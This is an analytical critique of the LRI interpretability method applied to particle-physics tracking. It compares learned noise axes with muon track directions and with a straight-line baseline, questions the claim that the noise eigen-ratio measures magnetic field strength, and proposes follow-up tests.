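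The position feature is a more serious concern. It is the unit vector r_v/‖r_v‖, which directly gives both networks the direction of each hit from the origin. In the ranking tests, every hit had the same constant feature, and the edges carried only the distances and directions between neighbouring hits. Miao and colleagues don't explain why they added the position feature.

They acknowledge that LRI needs "specific tuning" to produce detailed directional results. The penalty weight they used lies outside the range they searched for the ranking tests, and they don't say how they chose it. If they chose it by comparing results from several settings with the true velocities, a physicist with unlabelled data couldn't do the same.

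### How closely the noise follows the tracks

The test measures the angle between a muon's true velocity and the long axis of the noise, both in the x-y plane. An axis has no forward or backward direction, so the angle lies between 0 and 90 degrees, and random axes would average 45 degrees. The mean angle presumably covers only the muon hits, because the noise on background hits is nearly round and has no meaningful long axis.

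The competing method, GradGeo, takes the direction perpendicular to the gradient in the x-y plane. In the table, the number after ± is the standard deviation between training runs. The last column estimates the error of a straight line drawn from the collision to the hit, and does not come from the experiment.

| Field (T) | GradGeo, degrees | LRI-Gaussian, degrees | Straight line, estimated degrees |
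|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.89 ± 2.45 | 5.09 ± 0.97 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 18.85 ± 1.29 | 5.17 ± 0.42 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 34.79 ± 2.12 | 5.65 ± 1.05 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 30.57 ± 2.82 | 6.67 ± 1.17 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 30.27 ± 2.54 | 5.99 ± 1.71 | 1.9 |
| 12 | 37.22 ± 3.18 | 6.66 ± 1.25 | 2.3 |
| 14 | 38.01 ± 3.24 | 7.50 ± 2.37 | 2.7 |
| 16 | 39.23 ± 1.60 | 7.19 ± 1.00 | 3.1 |
| 18 | 38.01 ± 3.89 | 7.57 ± 1.20 | 3.4 |
| 20 | 36.26 ± 5.34 | 7.89 ± 1.03 | 3.8 |

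LRI's long axes are clearly not random, and their average error is about four to six times smaller than GradGeo's at every field strength. The small-noise calculation would predict a smaller gap, since in two dimensions it puts the long axis exactly at right angles to the gradient. One explanation is that learned noise averages over many positions, while the gradient at a single position is erratic. GradGeo's uneven results, which jump from 19 to 35 degrees between 4 and 6 T, fit this explanation.

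However, the comparison may also involve different classifiers. Miao and colleagues list the special settings for LRI but don't state whether GradGeo's classifier also received the position feature. A fairer baseline would average the gradient products ∇z∇zᵀ of LRI's own frozen classifier over fixed round noise. If the long axes of the averaged matrices also came within 5 degrees of the tracks, the improvement could not be credited to the generator.

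The remaining error of 5 to 8 degrees may persist because correcting it would lower the loss only slightly. If a long, thin ellipse is tilted 5 degrees away from the track, less than 1 per cent of its long-axis variance points across the track.

### A straight line from the collision

The Z boson decays almost immediately, so its muons start practically at the collision. A straight line from the collision to a hit is then a chord of the muon's circular track. At the hit, the angle δ between this line and the track satisfies

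sin δ = r/(2R) = 0.3Br/(2p),

where r is the distance of the hit from the collision in the x-y plane. The estimates in the table are for a 45 GeV muon and a hit 1 m out. At 2 T the line misses the track direction by about 0.4 degrees, while LRI misses it by 5.09. At 20 T the errors are about 3.8 and 7.89 degrees. The rule that every hit moves directly away from the collision therefore seems to beat LRI at all ten field strengths, and it needs no neural network.

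These figures are estimates, because Miao and colleagues don't state the range of the muons' momenta or the radius of the detector. The angles are smaller for hits closer to the collision and larger for muons that leave at a slant to the beam, because those muons have less momentum in the x-y plane. For hits 1 m out, the straight line would do as badly as LRI at 2 T only if the muons had about 3.4 GeV of momentum in the plane, which is implausibly low for most decays of a Z boson. At 20 T the two would be equal at about 22 GeV, and some of the muons may well have that momentum. The straight line's advantage is therefore secure in weak fields but less certain in strong ones. The dataset includes the measured momenta, so anyone can replace these estimates with an exact calculation.

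The location of the origin also matters, because it affects how closely the position feature matches the track direction. The captions of Miao and colleagues' pictures place the collision at (0, 0). In that case, the feature gives the generator almost the exact direction of the track, and the generator could do well by copying it. But Miao and colleagues also write that they centred the points of every sample at the origin, which could mean that they subtracted the average position of the hits. With ten tracks in random directions and hits about half a metre out on average, that average position would typically lie some 16 cm from the collision. For a hit half a metre out, the feature would then differ from the track direction by roughly 10 degrees. LRI's 5 degrees would be better than that, but still worse than a line from the true collision point.

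The feature could also influence the classifier's response to noise. If the program recalculates the feature from the noisy position, moving a hit sideways changes the feature's direction in the x-y plane, but moving it directly outwards doesn't. This alone could make outward movement less harmful. If the feature keeps its original value, as point features normally do in LRI-Gaussian, the classifier has the hit's exact direction from the origin however large the noise is. Miao and colleagues don't specify which version they used.

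The rise in LRI's error with the field doesn't show whether the generator's output follows the curved track or the straight line. If it follows the straight line with random errors that average 5.09 degrees, as at 2 T, the straight line's own error of 3.8 degrees at 20 T would raise the average to about 6.0 degrees. If it follows the curved track equally well at all fields, the average should stay at 5.09 degrees. The measured average at 20 T is 7.89 degrees, higher than both, so the output must also become less accurate for some other reason.

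The long axes may still describe the classifier correctly. At 2 T, the track and the straight line nearly coincide, and the classifier may well tolerate movement along both. But the experiment can't show that the noise has revealed the local direction of a curved track, because the position of the hit already gives that direction to within a fraction of a degree.

### Whether the noise measures the magnetic field

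Miao and colleagues' second claim is that the eigen-ratio of the noise in the x-y plane gives an almost accurate estimate of the field strength B, up to a constant factor. If so, the noise would be thinnest in weak fields and become rounder as the field grows, with an eigen-ratio ten times as large at 20 T as at 2 T.

Their explanation has three steps. The short axis of the noise points across the track, which is also the direction of the Lorentz force. The force is proportional to B. The momenta of the muons don't depend on B, so the ratio can indicate the field strength. But they don't explain why the variance of the noise should be proportional to a force, so this proportionality is observed rather than derived. The variance depends on how sharply the classifier's loss rises when a hit moves, and they don't connect that rise to the strength of the force.

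One could try to derive the ratio of the ellipse's axis lengths from the bulge of the track. The bulge is proportional to the magnetic field B, so it grows from 1.7 mm at 2 T to 17 mm at 20 T. At 20 T, moving the middle hit 1 mm sideways changes the apparent momentum by about 6 per cent, much less than at 2 T. A classifier that needs the momentum to a fixed percentage could therefore tolerate sideways noise with ten times the standard deviation. If the noise along the track stays near the reference level, the ratio of the axis lengths is proportional to B.

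But the eigenvalues are variances, so their ratio would be proportional to B² and would grow a hundredfold between 2 and 20 T. Miao and colleagues describe their measure in one place as the ratio of the two principal components' lengths and in another as the ratio of the two eigenvalues. These ratios can't both be proportional to B. If they plotted the ratio of eigenvalues, as the label "eigen-ratio" suggests, their values don't fit this derivation.

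Another derivation gives the right power of B but overestimates the noise along the track. A hit that moves a distance t along the tangent ends up t²/(2R) from a track of radius R, so if the classifier tolerates a sideways deviation w, the noise along the track can have a standard deviation of about √(2Rw). The ratio of the sideways variance to the variance along the track is then w/(2R), which is proportional to B. But for w = 1 cm at 2 T, the standard deviation along the track would be 1.2 m, far larger than the actual value.

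The field could also affect the eigen-ratio by making the task easier. A background particle with 1 GeV of momentum in the x-y plane has a track radius of 1.7 m at 2 T, so it can cross a detector with a radius of 1 m. At 20 T its track radius is 17 cm, and it curls back within 33 cm of the beam. Muons from a Z boson then stand out in the outer detector even if their hits are displaced by a fair amount, so the classifier needs less precision across the tracks and the noise becomes rounder. The eigen-ratio would then depend on how hard it is to separate muons from background, instead of on the curvature of the muons' own tracks.

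Exact proportionality also can't hold at all field strengths, because an eigen-ratio can't exceed 1, while the Lorentz force has no such limit. If the ratio were 0.5 at 20 T, for example, proportionality could not continue past 40 T.

Even between 2 and 20 T, the relation probably depends on the penalty weight β, because eigen-ratios depend on it. Suppose the ratio grows tenfold, from 0.05 at 2 T to 0.5 at 20 T, and the noise along the track is at the reference level. According to the small-noise formula, if β were ten times as large, the ratios for the same classifiers would be 0.34 and 0.91, which is less than threefold growth. If β were one tenth as large, the ratio would grow about seventeenfold. The ratio could therefore be proportional to B at β = 10 and clearly not proportional at other settings. Repeating the experiment with several values of β would show how much the result depends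 on β.

### Tests that could separate the explanations

The main follow-up to LRI doesn't repeat either result. Zhu and colleagues tested only which hits LRI ranks highest, and they list this as a limitation because the coordinates might contain finer patterns. The instructions in Graph-COM's *Learnable Randomness Injection (LRI)*, the official code repository, name the 2 T dataset for training but include no command for the direction experiment. Anyone repeating that experiment would have to start from the settings in the paper.

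The easiest new test needs only the existing events and the learned noise. The two muons have opposite charges and curve in opposite directions. At each hit, the straight line from the collision lies on a known side of the true track direction. One can therefore give every error a sign, positive if the long axis leans towards the straight line. The signed errors should average about zero if the generator follows the tracks, and a few degrees at 20 T if it follows the straight line.

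Random scatter shouldn't hide a difference of this size. If the 20 T dataset is as large as the 2 T one, its test set contains about 190 events with a decay, or 380 muon tracks. If the errors are bell-shaped, an average error of 7.89 degrees corresponds to a standard deviation of about 10 degrees. Even if all hits on a track share the same error, the mean error over 380 tracks would be uncertain by only about 0.5 degrees.

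Two changes to the position feature would test whether the generator copies it. The first is to train both networks with the constant feature from the ranking tests instead. If the error stays near 5 degrees, the position feature isn't needed. The networks would still receive the directions between neighbouring hits, but using those to find a track would be a genuine success. The second is to rotate the position feature of every hit by 20 degrees before giving it to an already trained generator, leaving the coordinates unchanged. If the long axes also turn by about 20 degrees, the generator is copying the feature.

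Slower particles would make the difference between the track and the straight line much larger. The J/ψ, with a mass of about 3.1 GeV, also decays into two muons, and if it decays at rest, each muon has only about 1.5 GeV of momentum. At 2 T and 1 m from the collision, the straight line would miss the track direction of such a muon by up to about 11 degrees if the muon leaves at right angles to the beam, and by more if it leaves at a slant. The classifier would have to be trained to detect these decays, because slow background particles in the present task have nearly round noise.

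Displaced decays provide a similar test without strong curvature. Some particles travel a measurable distance before they decay, so the tracks of their decay products don't lead back to the collision point. If a nearly straight track misses the collision point by 10 cm, the line from that point to a hit 50 cm from it differs from the track direction by about 12 degrees. An average error of 5 degrees on such tracks would be good evidence that LRI finds the direction of the track itself.

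The momenta in the dataset make it possible to test the field-strength claim at a single field strength, without a new simulation. The curvature of a track depends only on B/p, so halving a muon's momentum has the same effect on its track as doubling the field. If the eigen-ratio measures curvature, it should rise as momentum falls, even among muons in the same dataset with the same classifier. If it only reflects how easily muons can be separated from background, lower-momentum muons should not have rounder noise, and might have thinner noise because they look more like the background.
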